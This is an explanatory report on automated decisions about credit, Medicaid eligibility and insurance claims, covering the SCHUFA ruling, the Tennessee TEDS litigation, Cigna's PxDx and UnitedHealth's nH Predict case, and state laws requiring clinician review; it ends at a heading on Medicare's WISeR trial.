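Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban with exceptions, such as decisions that are necessary for a contract or have the person's explicit consent. National or EU law can also authorize automatic decisions if it includes safeguards. A lender can therefore decide without staff on the basis of a contract or consent, but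 it must let the applicant have a person intervene, give her side and contest the decision.

The case that tested these rules began when a German resident was refused a loan and asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only provided information to banks, which made the decisions.

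In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice was also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in applicants' protection. An applicant could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank would not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

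The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a bank employee sign off on whatever the score implies. It did not make all credit scoring illegal. The court left it to German judges to decide whether a national law validly authorized SCHUFA's scoring, and it did not define how heavily a bank must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers considered its scores important but not decisive on their own. If a bank actually weighs the score against the applicant's income and savings, the bureau may not have made the decision.

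A second Court of Justice ruling, in February 2025, concerned the right to an explanation. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automatic credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the check had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a package of changes to digital laws. One dispute was over the exception for automatic decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. It is hard for a bank with loan officers to argue that an automatic decision is necessary, because one of them could decide instead. The proposal would have let the bank use the exception anyway. The Commission presented this as a clarification, but AK Europa saw it as a move away from the general ban, and EDRi (2026),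 a network of digital rights groups, also objected.

The proposal soon met resistance from member states. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated February 20, revised the package for negotiation, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the changes to the structure of Article 22 appeared to have been dropped. As of March 2026, the Council and the European Parliament had not yet agreed on a final text, and the original article remained in force.

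## Medicaid renewals decided by state computer systems, 2013–2026

A state Medicaid agency has to check every other way a person might qualify before it ends her health insurance. Since 2014, federal rules have also required states to renew people's coverage from existing data whenever they can. States bought new computer systems for this work, and many people now keep their insurance each year without filling in a form.

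Some of these systems also ended coverage for people who still qualified. Thirty states reported in 2023 that they had been checking eligibility for whole families when they should have checked each person, and nearly 500,000 people were due to get their coverage back. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Tennessee's system had failed to consider several eligibility categories for people with disabilities.

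### More than 40 ways to qualify

To get Medicaid, a person must often fit a category, such as child, pregnant woman or disabled adult, as well as have a low income. Each category has its own income limit, and some also limit savings. Tennessee's program, TennCare, has more than 40 categories, according to the *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee in *A.M.C. v. Smith*, a class action by people who had lost coverage.

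Children, pregnant women and parents make up about 80 percent of TennCare's enrollees, and the state calculates income the same way for all of them. The categories based on age, blindness or disability use different rules. Some also depend on whether a person used to receive Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal cash benefit for elderly and disabled people with little money. In Tennessee, anyone on SSI gets Medicaid automatically. People can lose SSI when their Social Security benefits rise, but three categories let many of them keep Medicaid.

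The "disabled adult child" category is for people who became disabled before age 22 and lost SSI, for example because they began to receive Social Security benefits based on a parent's work. The state ignores those benefits when it counts their income. Under the "Pickle" category, the state ignores only the cost-of-living increases since the person lost SSI. The third category covers some disabled widows and widowers.

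Suppose a man receives $1,300 a month on his father's Social Security record, including $200 in cost-of-living increases since he lost SSI, and the income limit is $914. The Pickle rule excludes only the increases, which leaves him with $1,100 of countable income, so he doesn't qualify. He does qualify under the disabled adult child rule, which counts none of the $1,300. A computer that tests him only under the Pickle rule can therefore end his Medicaid wrongly, even if its arithmetic is correct.

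People also move between categories as they age, give birth, become disabled or change jobs. A woman whose pregnancy coverage is ending may qualify as a parent, for example, so the agency has to check categories other than the one she is leaving.

### Renewal without a form

States generally renew each person's coverage every 12 months. The agency first checks its own records and outside sources such as wage and Social Security data. If these show that the person still qualifies, in the same category or a new one, the agency renews the coverage and notifies them. They have to reply only if the information is wrong. US Medicaid law calls this automatic renewal "ex parte renewal."

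If the data don't show whether an enrollee still qualifies, the agency sends her a form with some of the answers filled in, and it may ask for proof. If she doesn't reply, the agency ends her coverage, even if she still qualifies.

When a Medicaid renewal fails the automatic check, the state usually sends the recipient paperwork to fill out, whereas a mortgage application that Freddie Mac's software did not approve went to an underwriter.

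William Monroe, one of the Tennessee plaintiffs, has had both legs amputated and cannot use a computer or fill in forms on his own. In July 2019 the state's system could not renew the benefit that paid his Medicare costs because outdated federal data made his income look too high. The system received that data only once a month, through an older computer. The state mailed him a form, but he did not reply. The sister who used to handle his mail was ill and died around that time. His sister-in-law and his lawyers intervened before the benefit ended. When the state renewed his coverage in March 2023, he did not have to send in any documents.

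Automatic renewal most helps people like Monroe, who qualify but struggle with paperwork. In Indiana, the programs that most often demanded paperwork had lost the largest share of their recipients. More evidence came after April 2023, when states resumed Medicaid terminations, most of which they had suspended during the Covid-19 pandemic. Over the next year and a half, more than 25 million people lost coverage, about seven in ten of them for procedural reasons such as an unreturned form, according to the health research group KFF. Some of the people who lost coverage for procedural reasons had found other insurance or knew they no longer qualified, so the figure does not measure how many eligible people lost coverage.

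An automatic renewal can also keep someone enrolled who no longer qualifies. The data may not show that she has taken a new job or moved to another state, and she may not know that she is still enrolled. Such mistakes cost the government money but don't cause anyone to lose coverage.

### Missing flags in Tennessee

Tennessee began looking for a contractor in 2012, but its new system was not ready when the federal rules changed in January 2014. The consulting firm Deloitte built the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System, or TEDS. The state's two older systems could not decide cases, but TEDS could gather data from state and federal agencies, apply the rules and make a decision without an employee. It often approved applications and renewals overnight.

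The court's opinion dates the launch to March 2019 in its introduction and to May 30, 2019 in its findings of fact. The difference may be because the state converted people's records in stages, some as early as January. Before the pandemic, the state was processing about 100,000 annual renewals a month and another 200,000 checks prompted by new information.

TEDS needed a flag in the Social Security data to test someone for the disabled adult child or widow categories. The state had the data, but TEDS did not load the flags properly. Until 2020, employees were supposed to search the incoming data for the flags, but they did not do so consistently. The state did not fix the loading until April 2023. For several months after the launch, TEDS also did not consistently load the information that should have triggered a Pickle test.

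Michael Hill qualified for Medicaid as a disabled adult child, but the conversion put him in the Pickle category, and TEDS then found his income too high. The state sent him a termination notice in May 2019. His sister appealed five days later, and in June his lawyers at the Tennessee Justice Center sent the state information showing his correct category. The state ended his coverage anyway, restored it in October while the appeal continued, and conceded its error in April 2020.

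Other people lost coverage even though they were still on SSI and should have qualified automatically. Carlissa Caudill, who has advanced lung disease, received a questionnaire that asked about breast and cervical cancer but not about SSI. She went without coverage for two months in the fall of 2019 and avoided treatment because she could not pay for it. After her lawyers wrote to the state, it checked her record and found the SSI payments.

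In 2020 the state began asking the Social Security Administration to confirm that a person had left SSI before ending coverage on that basis. The state did not add questions about past SSI to its questionnaires until September 2023.

TennCare's director argued that TEDS was designed to test every category, and that the errors came from bad data, employees' mistakes and other defects. Judge Waverly Crenshaw replied that the state was responsible for its software and its workers. Even if the director described the program accurately, the test gives the wrong answer when the flag is missing, and the person loses her insurance just as if the programmers had left the test out.

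Employees were not a dependable backup. In May 2023 one of them could not find Patrick Guyton's flag in the usual place and wrongly began the process of ending his coverage. His mother then wrote on the state's questionnaire that he had received SSI and was enrolled in a program for people with intellectual disabilities. The state still sent a termination notice and admitted its mistake only after she appealed.

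### Two families with one case number

During the conversion, the state also regrouped people into households and put some in the wrong one. DiJuana Davis's family shared a case number with another family in the old system, so the state merged the two families and mailed her letters to the wrong address. She never saw the state's requests and did not answer them, so TEDS ended coverage for her and her five children in August 2019.

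Davis found out three days later, when she called the state's call center. A worker wrongly told her that all she could do was reapply. She appealed the following week, and in October the state restored the family's coverage and backdated it.

Backdating coverage can pay old medical bills, but it can't provide care that a patient missed. Davis missed an operation that TennCare had already approved. By the time she could reschedule it, she was pregnant, and the judge found that the operation would have spared her significant complications during the pregnancy.

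The state could not tell which other families it had sorted wrongly, and relied on them to appeal or reapply. That was a weak safeguard against this mistake, because the letters explaining how to appeal could also go to the wrong address.

### Misleading letters and closed appeals

TEDS also assembled the termination letters, using if-then rules to choose the wording. Every letter included the statement "we looked at you for different kinds of coverage." The judge found this misleading because TEDS could not reliably evaluate some categories. Hill's sister had taken the statement to mean that the state had already considered him as a disabled adult child.

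Until December 2022, the state's letters also cited a 95-page set of rules instead of the specific rule behind each decision. More than 179,000 people received such a letter. The official in charge of eligibility admitted that federal law required a specific citation, but said other changes to the system had seemed more urgent. Indiana's letters had caused much the same problem, since people could not tell what they needed to dispute.

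State lawyers then screened the appeals and closed any they thought did not raise a "valid factual dispute." Samantha Turner told a call center worker in 2019 that if she, her husband and their baby had coverage, her other two children should have it too. She was right, because TEDS had approved the parents for a temporary form of Medicaid and failed to extend it to those children. The state asked her to identify its mistake, got no answer by the deadline and closed both appeals without a hearing. It did not restore both children's coverage until early 2020.

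TennCare received 88,604 timely appeals about terminations and renewals between March 2019 and October 2022:

| Outcome | Appeals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| State decided for the recipient without a hearing | 74,629 | 84.2% |
| Went to a hearing | 6,706 | 7.6% |
| Closed with neither a hearing nor a favorable decision | 5,767 | 6.5% |
| Recipient withdrew | 1,502 | 1.7% |

The 84.2 percent does not measure the software's error rate, because some people probably won by sending in a document they had failed to send earlier, and the table leaves out everyone who never appealed or appealed too late. The opinion gives no estimate of how many of the state's terminations were wrong.

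### What the Tennessee plaintiffs won and lost

The plaintiffs sued in 2020. In August 2022 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee let them represent a class of people who had lost TennCare since March 2019, but refused for the time being to order changes (*A.M.C. et al v. Smith*, 2022). After a five-day trial, Judge Crenshaw ruled in August 2024 that the state had violated the Medicaid Act, the constitutional right to due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act.

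Besides the untested categories and misleading letters, he faulted the state for hiding two kinds of relief. People who sent in missing papers within 90 days of losing coverage could have it restored and backdated, and those who missed an appeal deadline for a good reason could ask for an exception. The state left both out of its termination letters because it feared people would put off responding, but it offered no persuasive evidence that they would.

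The plaintiffs also lost several claims:

- They did not prove that the state must explain why a person fails to qualify under each of the 40-odd categories. The opinion lists this as a partial win near the beginning, but the detailed ruling rejects it.
- They failed to show that two passages about appeals in the state's letters were unlawful.
- They lost a claim about hearings that took longer than 90 days, because federal officials had temporarily waived the deadline.
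- They argued that the state had no system for accommodating people with disabilities. The judge found that it had one, "even if in name only."
- They did not identify anyone who had asked for help in person and failed to get it.

On three other issues, the plaintiffs won under the Constitution but not under the Medicaid Act. Crenshaw also wrote that TennCare and TEDS worked as intended for hundreds of thousands of people.

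The judge postponed the decision on remedies and ordered the two sides into mediation. He would hold a hearing on remedies if mediation failed, according to the Tennessee Justice Center's *A.M.C. v. Smith, Middle District of Tennessee*. Georgetown CCF's *Federal judge in Tennessee sides with individuals terminated from Medicaid* (2024) recommended restoring the plaintiffs' coverage retroactively and fixing the underlying problems. In September 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* confirmed that the ruling was not yet final and that the time for appeals had not started. News coverage of the case in July 2026 mentioned the 2024 ruling but no remedy or appeal.

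### One test for the whole family

On August 30, 2023, the federal Medicaid agency, CMS, told every state to check whether its system was renewing families as a unit. The rules require a separate test for each person because children can usually qualify at higher incomes than their parents.

Suppose a mother and her two-year-old son have an income at 150 percent of the poverty line, in a state that covers parents up to 138 percent and young children up to 200 percent. The agency should renew the boy automatically and send the mother a form. A system with the fault sends a form for both because one family member failed the automatic check. If the mother knows she earns too much to qualify and throws the form away, the state ends her son's coverage too, although it already had the data to renew him.

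Thirty states, counting the District of Columbia, had told CMS by September 21 that they had the fault. CMS expected nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, to regain coverage. It told the states to restore coverage for everyone affected, correct their systems, and, until they could prevent the error, stop ending coverage for people who might be affected.

The half million was an early total based on the states' own estimates. It concerned people who had lost coverage since renewals resumed that spring, so it probably missed anyone the fault had affected before the pandemic. States had bought their systems from several companies, so the same typing error is unlikely to have occurred in 30 states. Officials and programmers more likely misread the requirement in the same way, or reused a design based on that misreading.

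The Turners' case in Tennessee involved nearly the opposite mistake. TEDS gave the parents temporary coverage that should have extended to all of their children, so a system that treated each family member entirely separately would also have been wrong.

### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Medicaid software can also decide how much care a person gets. Arkansas pays for aides who help disabled people at home with tasks such as bathing, dressing and eating. Before 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her judgment to recommend the weekly hours. Starting in 2016, the nurse asked a long list of set questions, and a computer used some of the answers to sort the person into a group with a fixed number of hours. The nurse could no longer adjust the result.

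The state said the old method was subjective and the new one would treat similar people alike. That was a reasonable aim, since two nurses could easily recommend different hours for the same patient. Some people's hours went up, but others lost many hours of care. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of people whose hours had fallen, and the litigation revealed the errors in the code. The Verge reported in 2018 that the software company had used a version of the method that did not properly account for diabetes. The company had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. Recipients could hardly have found these mistakes themselves, because the state told them their new hours without a usable explanation of how it had calculated them.

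In 2018 a state judge barred Arkansas from using the method because the state had adopted it without proper public notice. The ruling left open how many hours of care a person like Dobbs needs. Correcting the code would not have settled that either, because officials had to choose how much care each group would get. Arkansas introduced a different assessment the following year.

### Michigan's disabled applicants

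Deloitte has contracts to build or run benefits systems in at least 25 states, according to KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled*. NPR also published the article on July 20, 2026, as *'I just wanted to give up'* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026). Michigan's system, Bridges, handles Medicaid and food aid and is separate from the state's unemployment system.

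Marie Noon, a former bank manager with a rare inflammatory disease, applied for Medicaid in August 2025 through a program for disabled people who work. The state was supposed to count only half of her earnings. If the limit were $2,000 a month, for instance, a worker earning $3,000 would qualify only if the computer listed her as disabled. The state told Noon that she was not disabled and earned too much. She spent months appealing and paid hundreds of dollars for her medicines before the state approved her in January 2026.

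Her lawyer, Anastassia Kolosova, believes Bridges failed to identify Noon as disabled even though the state already had the information. Kolosova's organization hears of perhaps two or three denials a month from the same program. Neither the state nor Deloitte would answer detailed questions about Noon's case.

The second Michigan problem concerned Plan First, which pays only for services such as birth control and treatment of sexually transmitted infections. In September 2024 a lobbyist for mental health providers wrote to a state official that Bridges was automatically moving people with long-standing disabilities into it. They lost the full coverage they depended on. Something similar happened in Texas in 2023 to Lilly Livingston, who has Down syndrome and was recovering from major surgery. Texas admitted that it had wrongly enrolled her in a limited women's health program but said her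 Medicaid never lapsed, which her lawyer disputes.

Michigan said it knew of no widespread or systemic problem with how Bridges handles disability categories. Deloitte said that it had found "no system anomalies causing routine denials" of Medicaid for disabled people, and that the states own the systems and specify how they work.

The evidence is stronger for the Plan First problem than for the one behind Noon's denial. A single documented case and a few calls a month cannot show whether Noon's denial came from a software fault, a data entry mistake or an employee's error. For Plan First, the state asked Deloitte for a change that took effect in January 2025. Bridges must now evaluate every other kind of coverage before approving someone for Plan First, which suggests that it could previously approve people without doing so. The state says the change was "not to correct system errors," but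 it had denied any problem with Plan First until reporters showed it the lobbyist's email.

In Michigan, Medicaid enrollment in the category that includes disabled people fell by 10 percent over about four years. The former head of the mental health providers' association found this unusual, because people seldom recover from a permanent disability. The state attributed the decline to several causes, including renewals after the pandemic and moves to other categories. The size of the decline does not show how many people lost coverage by mistake.

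Earlier reporting found similar problems elsewhere. Pradhan and Liss (2024), in *Medicaid for Millions in America Hinges on Deloitte-Run Systems Plagued by Errors*, described faulty notices, letters sent to wrong addresses and systems that froze for hours. Liss and Pradhan (2024), in *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions*, found that repairs could take years. A state that finds a fault may therefore have to keep using the software while it waits for a fix, and rely on its employees to catch the mistakes.

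### Systems for the new work requirements

In July 2025 Congress made these systems' work harder by passing the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The act will require most adults who qualify for Medicaid only because their state expanded the program to people with low incomes to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, unless they are exempt. States may start enforcing this early but must do so by January 1, 2027, unless the federal government grants an extension. They must also start renewing these adults' coverage every six months instead of every 12.

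The process resembles automatic renewal. The state first looks for proof in data it can already get, such as payroll records. If it finds none, it has to notify the person and give her 30 days to show that she meets the requirement or is exempt. If she doesn't, the state denies or ends her coverage.

The law also accepts a monthly income of at least $580, which is 80 hours at the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Payroll data can often show this. Quarterly wage reports, which Michigan's unemployment agency misinterpreted, do not show monthly earnings. Unpaid caregiving and volunteer work do not appear in wage records.

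Exemptions may be even harder to determine. The law exempts people who are "medically frail," including those with disabling or serious conditions, but a state's computer may have no record of an illness except past medical bills, which a new enrollee may not have. As in Tennessee, a missing entry could make the software apply the wrong rules, in this case to someone who should be exempt.

Arkansas tried a work requirement in 2018, and about 18,000 people lost coverage before a federal judge stopped it the following March. At first people could report their hours only through a website, and many did not understand what they had to do. The new law requires states to check existing data first, which should prevent some similar losses if the data are good enough.

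KFF Health News reported in July 2026 that states were rushing to update their systems and paying companies including Deloitte, Accenture and Optum millions of dollars to do the work. It cited a projection that the law as a whole would reduce Medicaid enrollment by about 7.5 million people by 2034. That figure includes people who will lose coverage because they no longer meet the rules, so it is not a forecast of computer errors. Senators had opened an inquiry into the contractors in October 2025 (Pradhan and Liss, 2025, *Senators Press Deloitte, Other Contractors on Errors in Medicaid Eligibility Systems*).

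The rules were still changing that autumn. Law360's *Judge Mulls Pausing Medicaid Work Rule For 'Frail' Recipients* reported that a federal judge in Massachusetts was considering whether to pause part of a new federal rule on how states decide who is medically frail. *Federal judge strikes down part of Trump Medicaid rule* (Knapp, 2026) reported that in late October 2026 a federal judge struck down part of a Medicaid rule after a group of states argued that officials had exceeded their authority by narrowing the exemptions. WWAY's *Federal judge ends Medicaid restrictions against patients with serious illnesses* (2026) reported that coverage had been at risk for 64,000 people in North Carolina alone. Any state that had already programmed the narrower exemptions had about two months to change its software before the January deadline.

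## Automatic denials and AI in insurance claims, 2019–2026

Health insurers can refuse to pay for a particular treatment even when the patient has valid insurance. Their computers had been paying routine claims for years with few objections. The disputes that began around 2019 were about refusals and whether a doctor or a computer had really made them.

An insurer that pays a claim by mistake loses money, but it can look for the mistake later and ask for the money back. If it refuses a claim by mistake, the patient or the doctor bears the cost and has to appeal. An insurer can pay a claim without a doctor's review, but many states require a doctor to review a refusal on medical grounds. Software can still refuse a claim for administrative reasons, such as a lapsed policy or a duplicate bill, as the older claims engines did.

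### Cigna's PxDx

In the fall of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor with bone pain, had a blood test for vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary." One of Cigna's medical directors signed the denial letter. According to a 2023 investigation by the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, the same doctor refused about 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022.

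Cigna screened claims with a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The company kept a list of tests and treatments, with the illnesses for which it accepted each one. The software compared the procedure and diagnosis codes on each claim and flagged any pair that was not on the list. Medical directors then signed the refusals in batches, without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 refusals. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

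Medicare's software also checks diagnoses against written coverage rules, so the comparison was not new. PxDx mainly made claims cheaper to deny. A review by a nurse and a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many small bills without one. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team built the system after Cigna recruited him in 2010, said insurers didn't want to spend more on a review than the bill was worth.

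In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It had been paying every claim for the test without review. Its staff estimated that PxDx would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. A full review would have cost more than that. The staff expected "a negative customer experience," but Cigna added the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete." It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not stop anyone from getting care. That last point is fair, although a patient who has to pay for one test may hesitate before the next. The claim about faster payment is harder to accept, because Cigna's own presentation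 on the nerve test attributed the savings to the new refusals.

The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in federal court in California, arguing that it had broken a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. In 2025 a judge allowed parts of the case to go forward.

### What a signature proves

A doctor's signature on a denial does not show that the doctor reviewed the case. If the law requires only that a physician make the decision, an insurer can produce 50 signed decisions after ten seconds of work. A former Cigna executive who helped conceive PxDx told ProPublica that his colleagues thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone," and that the company's lawyers had approved it. Maryland's insurance regulator, however, said that medical directors who merely rubber-stamped the software's output would have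 difficulty meeting the state's requirement to be objective and flexible in each case.

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, PxDx was formally at level 5, because a doctor approved each refusal. If the former employees described it correctly, the computer made the whole decision in practice. Michigan's unemployment agency had likewise credited an examiner with decisions that its computer closed within seconds.

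Better evidence of a real review would be that the doctor had the patient's record, had time to read it and sometimes disagreed with the software. But the monthly Cigna scorecards that reporters saw tracked how many PxDx cases each doctor had handled.

Van Terheyden appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records did not show an earlier vitamin D deficiency, though it would have been hard to document one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

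### nH Predict and UnitedHealth

PxDx checked bills for care patients had already received against a fixed list. The software in the UnitedHealth case makes predictions, and the dispute concerns patients who were still in a nursing home or waiting to enter one.

Older people often need a few weeks of nursing and physical therapy after a hospital stay. Many of them have Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer provides Medicare benefits. UnitedHealth, the largest such insurer, began using a company called naviHealth to manage this care in July 2019 and bought it in 2020. A naviHealth program called nH Predict compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how long she will stay, how much therapy she will need, how much she will recover and where she will probably go afterwards.

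If similar patients stayed 17 days on average, some went home after 10 and others needed 30. The estimate is useful for planning, but it doesn't show that a particular patient is ready to leave on day 17.

The families of several patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), they allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to decide how much care to cover, and threatened to fire employees who did not follow it. They also allege that patients who won an appeal soon received another denial, and that some patients got worse or died after losing coverage. The health news site STAT had reported that naviHealth's managers wanted stays kept within 1 percent of the predicted length.

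UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the program as a planning tool that helps staff arrange home care or safety equipment before a patient is discharged. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve coverage but cannot deny it. If they are unsure whether a stay is still necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 doctors. The company says these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

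If that is accurate, the arrangement is very different from PxDx, but the program could still affect the result by influencing which cases the doctors see, even if they never look at its estimates. Coordinators use it to help choose when to review whether a patient still needs to be there, and these reviews are when a case can go to a doctor for denial. Employees under pressure to match the predicted length of stay would have a reason to refer patients who stayed longer.

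A 2024 Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth denied 10.9 percent of requests for advance approval of post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022. UnitedHealth says its doctors never relied on naviHealth's nH Predict software to deny these requests, and that coordinators stopped using it for them in May 2023. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but these figures alone aren't enough to separate the software's effect from that of naviHealth's other practices.

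The court dismissed five of the seven claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they were based on. It let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract, in which it promised that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make the decisions. The case is now about whether the company kept the promises in its insurance documents, rather than whether each patient needed more care.

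In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgment, and how it evaluated and paid the coordinators. The company does not have to reveal the source code or the underlying data. The magistrate judge left open whether the program decides coverage. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, objected to a new defense concerning the premiums the plaintiffs want back, arguing that UnitedHealth should have raised the defense earlier.

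The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the judge to let them represent other patients. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

### Why reversals on appeal are not an error rate

The plaintiffs' most quoted figure is that more than 90 percent of the denials were reversed on appeal. They offer it as evidence that UnitedHealth knew the program was inaccurate. The figure does not show that the program is wrong 90 percent of the time, though news stories and social media posts have often presented it that way.

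Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims and patients appeal 50 of them, the 5 percent that Cigna expected for PxDx. If 45 of the appeals succeed, the reversal rate is 90 percent, but those 45 are only 4.5 percent of all denials. Nobody has checked the other 950, so the error rate could be anywhere from 4.5 percent, if all of them were correct, to 99.5 percent, if all of them were wrong.

As in Michigan and Tennessee, the people who appeal are not typical, and some win only because they send in a missing record. Patients who are very ill or can't afford to keep paying for a nursing home may give up even when they are right. An insurer may also give in because a case is not worth fighting. The plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of paying claims that reach the last stages of appeal to keep them out of court.

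A random sample of denials avoids most of these problems. The inspector general of the federal health department reviewed a random sample of requests for advance approval that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in one week of June 2019, and found that 13 percent met Medicare's coverage rules. An earlier study by the same office found that such insurers reversed about 75 percent of the denials that patients and doctors appealed, but that only about 1 percent were appealed. The studies cover different years and somewhat different kinds of denials, but they show how much the reversal rate on appeal can differ from the error rate among all denials. The sample also predates UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict by a month, so it doesn't measure that program's accuracy.

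Thirteen percent is still a lot of patients. A high reversal rate is a good reason to draw such a sample, and an insurer that has the records could do so without waiting for a lawsuit.

### Small property claims

Insurers have less trouble automating claims for lost or damaged belongings, because the items have prices and the insurer doesn't need a doctor's opinion. Lemonade, an American company that sells renters', home, pet and car insurance, became known for a claim it paid in three seconds in December 2016. After a customer reported the theft of a $979 parka, the company's software checked the claim against his policy, ran 18 fraud tests and sent payment instructions to the bank.

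Most Lemonade customers start a claim by answering a chatbot's questions and recording a short video. The software pays simple claims that pass its checks. It sends the others to an employee who handles that type of loss, for example when a burst pipe has damaged several rooms or the fraud checks have found something odd. By 2024 the company was telling investors it had automated about 55 percent of its claims.

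Lemonade has been less consistent about whether its software refuses claims. It told investors in its 2020 prospectus that the software paid or declined about a third of claims without human involvement. The following year it posted on Twitter that it analyzed customers' videos for "non-verbal cues" of fraud. After critics accused it of judging people by their faces, the company deleted the posts, denied the accusation and said it did not let artificial intelligence reject claims.

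Both statements could be true if the software denied only claims that failed a simple test, such as a loss smaller than the deductible, and Lemonade did not count this as artificial intelligence. Even so, a customer would want to know whether a person had read the claim before it was denied.

### Language models that read the file

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read much of the material that older claims engines had to leave to employees, such as doctors' notes, repair bills and photographs.

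In July 2025, the German insurer Allianz began using a system called Project Nemo in Australia to handle claims under A$500 for food spoiled when storms cut off the power. Many households file these claims at the same time. Seven AI agents divide the work. One checks the policy, for example, another compares the claim with weather data, and another looks for signs of fraud. They finish in less than five minutes, and an employee then reviews their summary and makes the final decision on payment. Allianz reported that the system had cut the time to settle these claims by 80 percent.

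A person still decides every Nemo claim, including those the agents recommend paying, which is more cautious than Lemonade's practice with simple claims. It is unclear how much this step adds for an A$200 claim, since an employee who sees only a summary may rarely find a reason to disagree.

India's National Health Authority runs a public insurance program for poorer and older people that receives more than 40,000 hospital claims a day, and it uses language models to help process them. EY's *Reimagining healthcare through AI-powered claims adjudication* describes the authority's Auto-Adjudication Engine, which reads scanned forms, handwritten notes and medical images in several languages. The engine checks that the required documents are there and belong to the right patient, then compares the treatment with government guidelines. The authority started with trials on common types of claims.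 According to EY, processing a claim now takes hours instead of weeks.

It is less clear who makes the decisions. EY, a consulting firm, calls the arrangement "human-in-the-loop" and says it frees staff for complex and expensive cases. That suggests people no longer examine every simple claim, but the phrase could describe an official who approves each result, one who reviews only refusals or one who monitors overall performance. Spending just two minutes on each of 40,000 claims would require about 167 full-time reviewers a day. EY also reports greater consistency, but a system can make the same error consistently, and EY gives no error rate.

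### Laws that require a clinician

California passed one of the first state laws on the subject, SB 1120, in 2024. Its supporters called it the Physicians Make Decisions Act. An insurer may use software to help review requests for care, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. It must take account of the patient's own history rather than rely only on data about a group. Other states have chosen different wording:

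| State | In force from | Rule on denials for medical necessity |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2025 | Only a physician or other qualified professional may decide, after considering the patient's history and circumstances |
| Texas | September 2025 | An automated system may not make the denial, even partly |
| Nebraska | January 2026 | An algorithm may not be the sole basis for the denial |
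| Arizona | July 2026 | A medical director must review each denial individually and use independent judgment |

Nebraska's rule is the easiest to satisfy, because an insurer could argue that a doctor's brief approval provided a second basis. Texas's is the strictest as written, but insurers and regulators may disagree about whether software that flags a claim for denial has "partly" made the decision. A doctor who signed PxDx refusals without opening the files would clearly break California's and Arizona's rules, but a regulator would still have to find out. None of the four laws sets a minimum time for a review or requires insurers to publish how often their doctors overrule the software.

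All four let insurers approve care automatically. They mostly do not restrict denials for administrative reasons, such as a missing form or a service the plan excludes.

Many patients fall outside these state laws. Federal law generally prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans with insurance through work. States also have little power over Medicare Advantage, as the UnitedHealth plaintiffs found. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage require a physician or another suitable professional to review a denial on medical grounds. In 2024, CMS told insurers that they could consider a predicted length of stay but could not end a patient's nursing home coverage on that basis alone.

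### Medicare's WISeR trial

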